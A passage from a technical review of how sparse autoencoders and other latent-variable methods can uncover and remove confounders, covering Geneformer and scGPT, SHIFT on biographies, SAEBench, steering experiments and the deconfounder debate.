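Real screens fit the assumptions less well. Condition 3 makes sense for two measurements of the same cell, but Jiang and colleagues have to use a different cell as the control. If the two cells are independent draws from the same population, the expected squared difference between their invariant latents is twice the variance of those latents. Reducing the penalty to zero would therefore make these latents identical for every cell and erase the differences in cell type or batch that they should contain. The reconstruction term counteracts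 this, so in practice training reaches a compromise that the theorem does not describe.

Condition 2 is also demanding. The main test used a screen by Norman and colleagues, which has 105 single-gene perturbations by Baek and colleagues' count. Jiang and colleagues trained only on these when they tested predictions for pairs of genes, and 105 perturbations are enough for at most 52 responsive latents. They tried models with up to 105 latent dimensions, but the theorem would not cover a model with more than 52 responsive ones.

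For perturbations of two genes, PerturbedVAE predicted expression with an error of 0.447, compared with 0.489 for a simple nearest-neighbour method and 0.613 for the foundation model Geneformer. In a separate comparison, an even simpler baseline that adds the effects of the two single perturbations did slightly better than PerturbedVAE (0.442 against 0.449). Jiang and colleagues point out that this additive baseline did much worse on another measure, the variance explained in individual cells. A model can predict the effect of a perturbation well without separating the batch from the cell type, so these results are little evidence of how well it handles technical variation.

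### Sparse autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT

The models above are trained to separate factors. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, instead looked for separate factors inside two foundation models that were already trained, Geneformer and scGPT. Each had been trained on about 30 million cells without labels showing which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on each layer of both models, with 32 latents active at a time. This gave 82,525 working latents across Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 across scGPT's 12.

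Training the autoencoders required no labels. To name the latents, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated each one most strongly and checked whether they overlapped more than expected with gene sets in five databases of known pathways, interactions and regulatory relationships. Between 45% and 59% of latents in each Geneformer layer matched at least one set, compared with 29% to 34% in each scGPT layer. Clear examples included latents for cell division and DNA repair.

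Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's latents are "invisible" to singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. A latent counted as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with one of its layer's top 50 axes. Fifty axes could hardly match more than a small fraction of 4,608 latents that point in widely different directions. A latent that matches no single axis may still be a simple combination of several, so the figure does not show that a linear method would lose the information. The claim that Geneformer fits more than 70 concepts into each dimension is similarly weak because it adds up the latents of all 18 layers. Each layer has four latents per dimension, a ratio that Kendiukhov chose.

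Ablation gives a better indication that some latents affect the model's output. Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated latents in layer 11 of Geneformer to zero, one at a time, and measured how the output changed. For the median latent, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the latent's annotated set as for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT found no such difference (a ratio of 0.98), but it had to use a made-up expression level of 1 for every gene, so it was not a fair test.

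The most demanding test asked whether the latents reflect regulation. A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, then suppressing that factor should change latents associated with those genes. Kendiukhov carried out the test on layer 11 of Geneformer as follows:

1. He took cells from a screen in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, and chose 100 of those genes, with 20 cells for each. Of the 100, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in a database called TRRUST.
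2. He passed these cells and a set of control cells through Geneformer and the sparse autoencoder.
3. He recorded which latents changed their activity significantly and by more than a minimum amount.
4. For each transcription factor, he checked whether the latents that changed were enriched for its known targets.

Suppressing a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed latents matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

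One possible reason was that the sparse autoencoder's training data had too little variety, since all the cells came from a single leukaemia cell line. To check this, Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture of these cells and 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells, and repeated the test on four layers.

| Training cells | Layer | Factors with matching latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia line only | 11 | 3 of 48 | 6.2% |
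| Several tissues | 0 | 0 of 48 | 0.0% |
| Several tissues | 5 | 4 of 48 | 8.3% |
| Several tissues | 11 | 5 of 48 | 10.4% |
| Several tissues | 17 | 1 of 48 | 2.1% |

In layer 11, the number of successful transcription factors rose from three to five with the new autoencoder, but none of the original three succeeded again. This looks more like chance than a partial understanding of regulation. For comparison, a test with a 5% false positive rate would pass two or three of 48 factors by chance alone.

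Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the autoencoder, and that such models encode co-expression (which genes tend to be active together) but very little about which gene controls which. The evidence fits this conclusion, as does the weak performance of Geneformer's embeddings in Jiang and colleagues' probe. But the test could also have missed regulation that the model does encode. Only 2.5 latents changed per suppressed gene on average, 20 cells is a small sample, and Kendiukhov notes that TRRUST lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships. A positive control would help, such as counting how many of the 48 factors have known targets that stand out in the raw expression of the same 20 cells. If that number were also close to three, the limitation would be in the data rather than the model. He ran the perturbation test only on Geneformer, so the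 conclusion is less secure for scGPT.

Co-expression is a poor basis for recognising a confounder. Two genes can rise and fall together because one controls the other, because both follow the cell cycle, or because some samples had better RNA than others. A latent variable that groups the two genes would look the same in each case. Even if it matched a known pathway, the cause could still be technical.

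The databases in the atlas describe biology, so they could not have identified a latent for a batch effect. Such a latent would most likely be among the roughly half of Geneformer's latents that matched nothing, or be labeled with whichever pathway the batch disturbed. A few of the unmatched latents formed clusters with similar genes, including genes for ribosomal proteins and for the assembly of mitochondrial complexes. The shares of ribosomal and mitochondrial RNA are also two of the quality checks in CRADLE-VAE. Those clusters could reflect real differences in how cells grow and produce energy, or damaged cells. Comparing the clusters' activity with the quality scores of individual cells would be a straightforward way to find out.

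## Experiments on correlated concepts in language models

Latents in a language model are often easier to interpret than those in Geneformer because the passages that activate them are ordinary text. For example, a latent for female pronouns is hard to mistake for anything else. Researchers can also choose text to control how often two concepts occur together, then check on other text whether a method has separated them.

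### A planted confounder in biographies

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses but gave it only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Gender also affects the wording of the biographies through names and pronouns, so it plays the same role as the hospital in the invented archive. To see what the classifier had learned, they tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

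The classifier was a linear model on activations from Pythia-70M, whose own weights stayed fixed. Marks and colleagues had already trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia, using about 2 billion tokens of general text and no labels. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent matters to the classifier. The measure is the change in −log p(correct profession) when the latent is set to zero. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated the change with gradients. They kept 67 latents with large effects.
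2. Have a person judge whether each latent is relevant to the task, from the passages that activate it most and the words whose probability it changes. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted the words "husband" and "née". A latent that responded to "nurse" and "RN" stayed in.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those latents still off.

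The table gives results on the balanced set, in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (male for professor, female for nurse), so 50 is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Restricted to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
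| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns also show what happens when gender and profession point in different directions. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

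profession accuracy = (a + b)/2,  gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

so b equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 0.5. For the original classifier, b is 24.5%, which means that it followed gender in three quarters of the conflicting cases. SHIFT raises b to 84.5%, and retraining raises it to 91.1%. Meanwhile a falls from 99.3% to 92.5% with SHIFT. This is no sign of damage, since the classifier trained on balanced data scores 92.4% on the same two groups. It is simply what happens when gender no longer helps.

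This is the strongest result so far for using label-free latents to remove a confounder. Gender labels were used only to score the outcome, not to train the autoencoders or guide the human choice of latents. The profession labels could not have helped to distinguish gender from profession, because the two matched exactly in the training data. On the worst group, the human choice of latents gave 76.0%, compared with 62.9% when latents were chosen with gender labels.

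The distinction, though, came from the person in step 2, who didn't need to suspect gender in advance but had to recognise it and know that it should not count. Gender is an easy case. Volunteers, mostly machine-learning researchers, gave latents from this task an average interpretability rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents. When Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up. A latent for a fading scanner lamp might also be hard to interpret.

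### Who or what picks the latents

Having a person read every latent is slow and hard to reproduce, so later work automated that step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes two substitutes. One uses a language model to judge the latents. The other trains a probe to predict gender, then picks the latents that contribute most to the probe's prediction. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the labelled balanced set instead. It ranks latents by their effect on gender accuracy, tries ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and chooses the number that gives the best profession accuracy on development data.

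The version in common use today is the spurious correlation removal test in SAEBench, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the test relies on the probe for gender. Selecting the latents therefore requires gender labels, even though training the autoencoders does not. A high score shows that a small group of latents contains most of the information about gender, but not that someone without gender labels would have found that group.

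*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returns to selecting latents by hand. It trains a sparse linear classifier directly on the latents and ranks them by their classifier weights. A person then identifies those that correlate with gender. On three language models, it reports profession accuracy similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, with gender accuracy close to 50%. This is encouraging because SHIFT's original result came from a single small model, but the experiments still cover only gender as a confounder in biographies.

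### Why larger dictionaries can do worse

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They ran the removal test on Pythia-160M and on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They ablated between 5 and 500 latents at a time and focused on 20, few enough for a person to inspect.

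They chose ablation because it is a demanding test. Setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it, whereas strongly activating a few latents may change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow concepts at several levels at once, did best, although it reconstructs activations slightly less well than some other designs. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs like this one beat the others by 30–40% on tests including removal. For most other designs, removal got worse as the dictionary grew. The decline persisted when they ablated more latents, so it probably didn't happen just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

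They suggest two other causes. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a narrow latent activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. The name "Mary", for instance, nearly always implies a woman. An autoencoder could activate both a "Mary" latent and a "female" latent on the name, but it uses fewer active latents if the "Mary" latent represents both concepts. The "female" latent then means "female, except for Mary". A person who reads its top passages will see an ordinary gender latent and ablate it, but the gender information in the "Mary" latent will remain.

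In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often latents miss cases they should cover. They gave a language model passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. These conditions excluded rare latents and any that needed a long context, which may have favoured simpler ones. Among the 1,347 tested latents that were easy to interpret, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in line with the removal results.

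The training method also matters. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of 1, which reduces dead latents and makes dictionaries more consistent between seeds. On Pythia-160M, this improved removal scores at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training did slightly better when up to about 110 latents were active at once, and aligned training did better beyond that. They suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, but the Gemma result suggests the opposite, since the gain grew as more latents were active.

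All of these tests introduce a perfect or near-perfect association between two concepts, then measure how well one of them can be removed. They provide little evidence about what happens to the latents as two concepts become more correlated.

### Generated sentences with controlled correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this with generated text. They wrote a grammar that produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with known values for four concepts:

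- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

A typical sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is active, present tense, positive and about science. The main experiment correlated the science domain with positive sentiment, at target correlations from 0 to 1. A second experiment correlated past tense with passive voice. The test sentences had no such correlations, so a latent that mixed science with positive sentiment would score badly on them.

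Mueller and colleagues passed the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations. They used the familiar ReLU design, which penalises activity, as well as TopK, SpADE and the sparse shift autoencoder. SpADE activates latents according to their distance from the input, which lets it represent concepts with more irregular shapes. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of sentences. They also included published autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large natural-text datasets.

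The shift autoencoder receives the difference between the activations of two sentences:

Δz = activation(second sentence) − activation(first sentence)

Anything the two sentences share cancels out. If only the tense changes, for example, Δz should contain the effect of tense and little else. The autoencoder compresses Δz into a list of concept changes, with a limit on their total size, and then rebuilds Δz from the list. Mueller and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can identify concepts if the sentences in each pair differ in sparse enough ways.

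Their pairs fit this description only loosely, because they matched each sentence with another chosen at random, without using labels. When the concepts are uniformly distributed, two random sentences differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, and only about 15% of pairs differ in exactly one. Träuble and colleagues gave their image models much more help, since every pair differed in a single factor.

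Training the autoencoders required no concept labels, although the researchers controlled which concepts varied and how often they occurred together. Labels then entered when they matched latents to concepts. For each concept value, such as "science", they took the latent that correlated most strongly with it in training. They measured the correlation again on the test sentences and averaged the results:

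score = average of correlation(best latent, concept value)

The average is taken first over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts. The comparison baseline was a set of linear probes trained with labels for every concept value. The probes were trained on the same correlated data as the autoencoders, so any gap between them was not due to one method having less correlated data.

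### Probes against label-free latents

Probes scored well above every autoencoder up to a correlation of 0.9. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

The gap is partly due to an uneven comparison, since a probe can combine every coordinate of the activation, whereas the autoencoder has to represent the concept with one latent. Mueller and colleagues also trained probes that could use only a limited number of latents. With about ten latents, probes on the TopK and shift autoencoders performed nearly as well as a probe on the whole activation. Probes on the ReLU autoencoder were still improving at 50 latents. Much of the information that single latents lacked was therefore spread over several latents, and finding those latents still required labels.

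More detailed scores support the same conclusion. The latents scored high on disentanglement, meaning most were useful for predicting only one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept had many latents. SHIFT likewise had to remove 55 latents, though some probably carried the same information through successive layers.

The scores of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training data and then declined. In the experiment with tense and voice, probe scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. Labels become less useful as the correlation rises because fewer examples distinguish the concepts. Two evenly split yes-or-no concepts agree in 75% of examples at a correlation of 0.5 and in 95% at 0.9. At 0.9, a probe for science that actually detects sentiment would therefore be wrong on only one in 20 training sentences.

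The shift autoencoder's score stayed steady as the target correlation rose to 1. The method was the best or close to the best of the label-free methods, although on Gemma-2-2B it did no better than autoencoders trained on natural text. The steady score is the paper's most interesting result for unrecorded confounders, because a correlation of 0.6, as in the invented archive, would barely affect such a method.

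The flat line up to a correlation of 1 needs explaining, because Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can separate two fully correlated concepts without further assumptions. They write that sentiment stayed uniform outside the science domain. If so, a third of the sentences in the other domains would be positive, even if every science sentence were positive too. With four equally common domains, the correlation would then be only 0.58, and many positive sentences would not be about science. They also write that they chose examples to match the target correlation as closely as possible, which would require a different mixture. It is therefore unclear how often one concept appeared without the other at the highest settings.

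The shift autoencoder also used the last layer of each language model, while the others used a middle layer. Mueller and colleagues note that this could explain some differences, but in pilot experiments the other designs did worse on the last layer. A steady score is also not necessarily good, because a latent that mixes two independent concepts equally still has a correlation of 0.71 with each.

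Neither this experiment nor SHIFT tests a network that was itself trained on confounded data. Pythia and Gemma had learned from large amounts of varied text, in which writing about science is often negative and many professors are women. Only Mueller and colleagues' probes and autoencoders, and the linear classifier in SHIFT, were trained on the correlated data. A pathology model trained on archives where scanner and disease are correlated might already have merged the two, as Leemann and colleagues suspected their β-VAE had at high correlations.

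### Steering one latent at a time

Increasing the activation of a latent that responds only to science might still change other concepts. To test this, Mueller and colleagues raised the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest activation in training and passed the result through the rest of the language model. They added back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that any change would come from steering.

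Labelled probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that a concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent.) Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in concept j when they steer the latent for concept i. They defined two scores:

selectivity of latent i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

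In both sums, j ranges over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity falls as a latent has more effect on concepts other than its own, and independence falls as a concept responds more to latents meant for other concepts. A score of 1 means that the intended effect equals all the unintended ones combined. Scores can exceed 1 because the denominator excludes the intended effect.

The table gives the average scores, with the best single latent or concept in brackets.

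| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
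| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept but also had large side effects. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. Steering each latent can affect seven to nine other concept values, so if the side effects were equal, each would be around 40% as large as the intended effect.

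The shift autoencoder's success at finding concepts under correlation did not carry over to steering. TopK had higher average selectivity in all four comparisons, although the difference was small for Pythia at 0.9 (0.53 against 0.50). Stronger correlation in the training data also did not reliably make steering worse. TopK's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma. The side effects were already present when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated, so the planted correlation can't be their main cause.

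One possible cause was the choice of latents, since the latent that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one through which the model expresses it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the final probe. Steering these latents had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower, so choosing latents this way did not solve the problem.

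Steering strength could be another cause, since steering at five times the highest activation in the training data gives the later layers unusual inputs. The table covers only this strength, so it doesn't show how selective the latents would be within their normal range.

### Side effects without interactions

Mueller and colleagues then checked whether the latents interfered with one another. They steered two latents separately, added the two changes in log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. If the latents did not interact, the two figures would agree:

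Δ(both) = Δ(first) + Δ(second)

The sum accounted for 98–100% of the variance in the actual change across all three designs, both language models and both levels of correlation. The test used strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. Large effects dominate this measure, so small interactions at ordinary strengths could have gone unnoticed, but there were clearly no large ones.

Latents can act separately and still each affect several concepts. As a hypothetical example, suppose that steering the science latent raises the log-odds of science by 4 and of positive sentiment by 2, while steering the sentiment latent raises the log-odds of science by 1 and of positive sentiment by 3. If the latents don't interact, steering both raises the log-odds of science by 4 + 1 = 5 and of positive sentiment by 2 + 3 = 5. Each latent's effect is the same whether or not the other is also steered,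 even though both latents change both concepts.

In the simplest case, where effects grow in proportion to strength, the change in concept j is

Δⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ Sᵢⱼ

where αᵢ is how strongly someone steers latent i and Sᵢⱼ is its effect on concept j per unit of strength. The absence of interactions means that the formula has no products such as α₁α₂. Selectivity would require Sᵢⱼ to be zero whenever i and j differ, which is an entirely separate condition.

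The gap between detection and steering has a similar explanation. An autoencoder's encoder determines when a latent switches on, but steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation. The later layers may respond to that direction in several ways. If vᵢ is the decoder direction and rⱼ is the direction that raises concept j most quickly, the side effect for a small change is approximately

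αᵢ ( rⱼ · vᵢ )

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and few active latents, and neither goal requires such right angles. The science latent can therefore switch on only for science and still push the model towards positive sentiment.

This makes a confounder's contribution harder to measure. Suppose steering a scanner latent raises a classifier's tumour score. The classifier might use the scanner as evidence, or the latent's direction might also raise the tumour signal directly. Varying only the scanner latent and measuring only the tumour score can't distinguish these explanations.

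Because the effects do not interact, someone who has measured them all could combine latents so that the side effects cancel. In the example, steering the science latent by 1 and the sentiment latent by −2/3 raises science by 3.3 and leaves positive sentiment unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not test this correction, and it would require a labelled probe for every concept that should stay unchanged.

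### From small models to large ones

Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B about 2 billion, far fewer than the largest current language models have. Researchers use them because training autoencoders is expensive and other teams have published dictionaries for these models. Marks and colleagues call this training the main obstacle to applying their method to larger models.

Results do not always transfer between Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. In SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders removed gender better than other designs on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent professions and demographic groups less robustly, so the test may partly measure the language model rather than the autoencoder. Brzozowski and Chung's method helped consistently on Pythia-160M but had mixed results on Gemma.

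The steering results are no easier to extrapolate. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's latents as less independent than Pythia's, but in their table Gemma's average independence is lower in three of six cases and higher in the other three. TopK autoencoders reconstructed about 94% of the variance in Pythia's activations and 73–78% in Gemma's, so more of a concept could be missing from the latents of Gemma, the larger model.

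Results could improve or decline at larger scale. A larger model may represent a concept such as gender more distinctly, which should make it easier to isolate. But it probably also represents more concepts, and a dictionary large enough for them may split or absorb the broad ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the removal scores of most designs and the sensitivity of their latents declined as dictionary size increased. The Matryoshka results suggest that a better design can avoid at least part of this decline.

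The 2026 tests do not settle the question. Brzozowski and Chung used the same two models as the main SAEBench comparison and leave larger ones to future work. SAEBench also includes published autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, but its main conclusions come from the 2-billion-parameter model. Repeating the biographies test on a much larger model would not be enough, because models of any size can easily recognise gender in text. It would be more useful to plant a confounder with no obvious words of its own, such as a slight difference in how two sources format or edit their text, and ask people who don't know about it to find its latents.

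## From a separated latent to a causal explanation

Someone who has found the latent for a hidden influence, such as a fading scanner lamp, still has to work out how that influence affects the model's answers. Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The latent correlates with the scanner | A record of the scanner for some slides, preferably slides that played no part in finding the latent |
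| Changing the latent changes the model's output | Ablation or steering inside the network, with no record of the scanner |
| Changing the scanner would change the model's output | Scans of the same tissue on both scanners, or records of whatever ties the scanner to the tissue |

A latent can follow the scanner perfectly even if the classifier gives it no weight. Rescanning a slide can also change the score when no single latent follows the scanner, because the effect may be spread over many latents. Carloni and colleagues put the same specimens through six scanners and measured the scanner's effect without looking for a scanner latent.

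### One archive and two attributions

In the invented archive, half the slides come from each scanner. The tumour rate is 0.8 on scanner A and 0.2 on scanner B. If we replace the classifier that relied on tint with a perfect one, every tumour slide scores 1 and every healthy slide scores 0. This model ignores the scanner, but its average score is still 0.8 for scanner A and 0.2 for scanner B, a difference of 0.6.

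How much of the score comes from the scanner? Let t be 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 for scanner A and 0 for scanner B. An analyst who wants uncorrelated latents could take the scanner first, then keep only the part of t that the scanner does not predict:

z₁ = s,  z₂ = t − 0.2 − 0.6s
score = 0.2 + 0.6z₁ + z₂

Another analyst could take the tumour first:

z₁ = t,  z₂ = s − 0.2 − 0.6t
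score = z₁ + 0 · z₂

The scanner latent has a coefficient of 0.6 in the first version and 0 in the second, so it accounts for 36% of the variance in the score in the first and none in the second. In both versions, the two latents are uncorrelated and together contain all the information in t and s. With the symmetric whitened axes described earlier, the scanner's share would be 10%.

A stricter statistical criterion would not help. The archive has as many healthy slides from scanner A as tumour slides from scanner B, so its counts stay the same if we swap the roles of t and s. Any criterion that depends only on how the latents are distributed, such as correlation, independence or sparsity, therefore gives the two pairs the same score.

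The scanner-first pair also shows that two of the three claims can be true while the third is false. Its z₁ has a correlation of exactly 1 with the scanner, and changing it changes the output. A tumour slide from scanner A has z₂ = 0.2, so setting z₁ to 0 lowers its score from 1 to 0.4, but rescanning the slide on scanner B would leave its score at 1. The results differ because changing z₁ while holding z₂ fixed also removes 0.6 of the tumour, which rescanning does not do. A latent can therefore pass a correlation test and an ablation test even when the scanner does not affect the model.

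Records of both variables would settle the matter. The score is 1 for tumour slides from either scanner and 0 for healthy ones, so we can compute the average score that each scanner would give if it imaged the whole archive:

scanner A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
scanner B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The scanner's effect is the difference, 0. This calculation requires that, within each group, nothing else influences both the scanner and the score (unconfoundedness), and that both scanners occur in every group (positivity, or overlap). Grouping by tumour status satisfies both conditions here, but grouping by hospital would violate overlap because each hospital owns only one scanner.

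### Inferred latents as substitutes for missing records

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, argued that an inferred latent can replace an unrecorded confounder when a study has many possible causes. One of their examples asks how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because it affects both who gets cast and how much the film earns. It also shows up in the cast lists, since actors who make action films tend to appear together.

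Their method, the deconfounder, has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the casts. In such a model, each film has a latent z, and the actors' appearances are independent of one another once z is known.
2. Compute the expected value of z for each film from its cast.
3. Include this value in the revenue model as a substitute for the unrecorded confounders.

The method needs the casts and the revenues but no genre labels. Wang and Blei make two main assumptions. The first is that the factor model describes the casts well, which researchers can check by comparing its predictions with held-out data. The second is that no unrecorded confounder affects only one actor. Researchers cannot check this, but Wang and Blei point out that it is still weaker than the usual assumption of no unrecorded confounders at all. They regard some established methods in genetics, such as using principal components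 to represent ancestry, as variants of the deconfounder.

In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) showed that a good factor model is not enough for a causal explanation. In his first counterexample, a confounder U influences several causes and the outcome, all relationships are linear, and all noise is Gaussian. The table applies his formulas to a small case with three causes.

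| | Truth | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each cause on the outcome | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.225 |
| Effect of U on each cause | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Variance of U | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Effect of U on the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise variance of each cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise variance of the outcome | 1 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

All three columns imply the same variances and covariances for all the observable variables. For example, each cause has a covariance of 1.4 with the outcome in every column. So no amount of data could rule out the column in which the causes have the opposite effect. This problem arises because the scale of U is unknown, and D'Amour shows that adding more causes does not in general solve the problem.

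In his second counterexample, the factor model has only one solution, but the causal effect remains uncertain. Say that 20% of all films are action films, and that among films with a certain cast, half are action films and half are hits. The factor model can recover these shares of action films, but not which of the hits were action films. If all of them were, the cast succeeds only in action films, and giving it to every film would produce 20% hits. If none were, it would produce 80%. D'Amour proves more generally that, without restrictions on how the causes and the confounder jointly affect the outcome, the data identify the causal effects only if there was no confounding.

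A large enough cast might reveal the genre of each film exactly, which would remove this ambiguity but violate overlap. If the cast determines the genre, the same cast never appears in two genres, so we can't compare its films across genres. Imai and Jiang (2019) made this their main objection in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. They add that assumptions about the outcome can avoid the problem but may severely limit where the method applies.

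Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) questioned the logic of the method in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, because a latent that makes the causes independent of one another need not make them independent of how the outcome would have turned out anyway. In a film version of their simplest counterexample, two actors each appear in half of all films, independently of each other. Neither has any effect on success, but the films that employ exactly one of them happen to be the ones that would succeed with any cast. Because the two actors' appearances are uncorrelated, a factor model finds nothing to correct, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that hiring exactly one of them guarantees a hit.

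Wang and Blei (2019), in a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, had already rejected an earlier version of this criticism and denied that their paper contained foundational errors. They wrote that their theorems require the causes to determine the substitute confounder exactly, which becomes possible as the number of causes grows and the number of latents stays fixed. They agreed with their critics that the confounder is then effectively observed. They also listed limitations. For example, the method reduces bias but increases variance, and they don't recommend it when one cause influences another, as in a time series.

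After the 2020 counterexamples, Wang and Blei proposed two new assumptions. In an update that April, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these let a factor model control for confounding, but called the resulting claim unsurprising. They also argued that the assumptions break the original theorems, which use the expected outcome for a given set of causes and a given value of the substitute. If the causes determine the substitute, most such combinations are impossible. Their example is the expected outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10.

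By then, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that a factor model of the right form can recover a confounder that affects many measured variables. Ogburn and colleagues say such methods work when the latent captures a structure that the causes and the outcome really share, such as kinship in genetic studies, and that a latent that only makes the causes independent is not enough. But even a perfectly recovered confounder leaves the overlap problem, which also arises in neural networks. Every latent is a function of the embedding, so no archive of slides can show what happens when the scanner latent changes and the embedding does not. Researchers who adjust for this latent when estimating the embedding's effect on, say, a patient's relapse have to assume a form for the relationship, such as additive effects.

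One way forward is to use measured variables as proxies for the confounder. *Multiple Causes* (2019) shows that some causes can serve this purpose when researchers estimate the effects of others. D'Amour also recommends proxies, which require extra variables but no assumption about the form of the relationships.

### Causal definitions of disentanglement

The archive example suggests that uncorrelated latents are the wrong goal. Suter and colleagues, followed by Reddy and colleagues, proposed definitions of disentanglement that allow the true factors to be confounded. The definition that Marconato and colleagues use, under which tumour and scanner are disentangled despite their correlation, comes from this work. If do(·) stands for forcing a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes, and C for the common causes, the condition for every factor Gᵢ is

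p( Gᵢ | C, do(other factors) ) = p( Gᵢ | C )

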